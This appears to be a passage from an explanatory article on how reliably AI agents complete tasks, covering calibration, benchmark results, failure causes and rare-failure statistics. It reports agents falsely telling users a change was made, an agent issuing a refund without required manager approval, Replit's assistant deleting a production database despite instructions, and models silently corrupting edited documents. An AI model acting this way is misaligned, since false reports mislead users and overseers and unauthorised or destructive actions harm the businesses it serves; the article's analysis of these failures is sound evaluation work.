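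For GPT-5.2 Codex, however, the new prompt lowered the estimates for working and failing patches by about the same amount, so subtracting a constant from the ordinary estimates would have had about the same effect. The other two models lowered their estimates more for failing patches. If this difference holds up, the new prompt helps them distinguish failing patches from working ones, but with 100 problems it could be chance.

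These results don't necessarily conflict with the Princeton study's finding that newer models are better calibrated, because overconfidence depends partly on task difficulty. An agent that always reports 75% confidence is well calibrated on tasks it completes about 75% of the time, but far too confident on SWE-bench Pro.

### When the report is right and the record is wrong

Single-pass generation produces only text, but an agent also takes actions, and what it says it did can differ from what it actually did. In an example from Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, a traveller asks for a quiet room away from the lifts. The agent looks up the reservation and replies that it has added the request, but the booking's special-requests field is still empty, and the traveller finds out at check-in. This is a silent failure, in which the conversation looks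 like a success and nothing alerts the user.

ThinkingBox detects such failures by ignoring most of the conversation and inspecting the database. Each task starts from a known set of records and defines how they should look at the end. The agent can take any route, as long as the final records are right. A second model judges only points that have no database value, such as whether the agent mentioned that the hotel couldn't guarantee the room. Microsoft ran 12 models on 507 business tasks, in areas such as retail, travel and car insurance, with 20 attempts per task. Three of the models show how differently systems can behave on repeated attempts:

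| Model | Average success | At least one success in 20 | 20 successes in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.9% | 70.0% | 13.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.7% | 84.2% | 3.2% |

GPT-5.4, the best model in the test, succeeded on every run of 128 tasks, failed on every run of 45, and had mixed results on the other 334. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 had almost the same average, but Kimi solved more tasks at least once and Claude repeated its successes more often. Kimi would be the better choice for someone who can check each result and retry, and Claude for someone who can't.

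Microsoft also sorted the failed runs by their main cause. In 77.5%, a tool returned an error or a lookup found nothing, and the agent did not recover. In another 12.1%, the agent changed a record successfully but made the wrong change, and in 2.5% it never attempted the change. The remaining 7.9% failed mainly because of a poor final reply. Most failures therefore left a trace in the log, even if the customer saw none, and a scaffold could have caught many of them by preventing a run from finishing after an unresolved error. The wrong changes are harder to detect because every tool call worked. Microsoft doesn't give the share of failed runs in which the agent claimed success.

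Reading the record back before replying would have exposed the missing room request, but it would not have helped in a case from Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them*. A traveller wanted to switch a $1,450 booking from a suite to a cheaper room, which company policy allowed only with a manager's approval. In 15 of 20 attempts, Qwen3.8-27B changed the room without approval, refunded the money, marked the ticket as solved and told the traveller the change was done. The records matched the agent's intended changes, which broke the policy, and a majority vote over the attempts would have selected the same violation.

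Better models may also do damage that is harder to notice. IT Brew describes a Microsoft Research experiment in which models made a long series of edits to the same document. Weaker models mostly damaged documents by deleting content, while leading models mostly corrupted it, and an altered paragraph is harder to notice than a missing one. The researchers designed the experiment as a stress test, so it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

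### Wrong answers and wrong actions

An agent may delete the wrong file before anyone reads its reasoning, whereas a single-pass answer that names the wrong file does no damage until a person acts on it. Rabanser and colleagues describe an incident in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live production database despite instructions not to. Those instructions were only text in the model's context, and the assistant still had the access it needed to delete the data.

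Wrong answers can do harm too. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. He bought a full-price ticket, the airline refused the refund, and a tribunal ordered it to pay damages. But the customer could have checked the policy before buying, and money could make up for the loss.

The Princeton study scores this kind of harm separately, as the chance that a run breaks a rule multiplied by the average severity of the violations. The most serious violations count as 1, moderate ones as 0.5 and minor ones as 0.25. Recent models broke fewer rules, and most of their violations were minor or moderate. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

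The weights are hard to defend for rare disasters. An agent that commits minor violations in 10% of runs gets the same risk score, 0.025, as one that commits the most serious kind in 2.5% of runs, but few companies would consider a deleted customer database only four times as bad as a minor violation. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a related reason. If an agent behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%, an average can hide the catastrophes.

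Rare failures can outweigh the savings from all the successes. Suppose an agent saves a company $5 of staff time on every refund, but one refund in 1,000 causes a $10,000 loss. These losses average $10 per refund, so the company loses a net $5 per refund even though the agent works 99.9% of the time.

Testing can easily miss a failure this rare. If an agent completes n independent runs without a harmful failure, its true rate of such failures could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a harmful failure. Five attempts at each of 26 airline tasks make 130 runs. Even with no harmful failures, those runs could only rule out rates above about 2.3%, and repeated attempts at the same task provide less information than attempts at new ones.

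Retries are also less useful when actions can't be undone. ThinkingBox restores the original records before every attempt, so a failed attempt wastes only computation. A real booking system isn't reset between attempts, so an agent that needs four attempts may leave three wrong changes behind. The chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is relevant only if the scaffold can undo the failures or the agent works on a copy.

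For these reasons, Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be more reliable the more it does without supervision. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably can be a useful programming assistant, because a programmer reviews its suggestions before they take effect. The same agent might be unacceptable if it issued refunds on its own.

### How often agents finish without help

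OpenAI has estimated how often agents complete the work that its own researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18. A task counts as completed only if the agent finished it without human intervention.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
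|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If agents failed at a constant rate throughout a task, a 46% success rate on the shorter tasks would imply about 21% on tasks twice as long. The actual success rate was 35%, which is more consistent with the falling failure rate that Hamilton found in METR's data. But researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and they may hand over a six-hour task only when it looks suitable for an agent.

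According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. In interviews, OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement.

The remaining 54% of the shorter tasks include some that the agent finished after a person stepped in. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. In that edition, an AI agent classified the outcomes, and OpenAI left out uncertain cases. If the classifier counted some silent failures as successes, the true success rates would be lower.

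The success rate varied more with the kind of work than with its length. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. EconoTimes doesn't break down these two groups by length, so some of the gap may reflect longer coding tasks.
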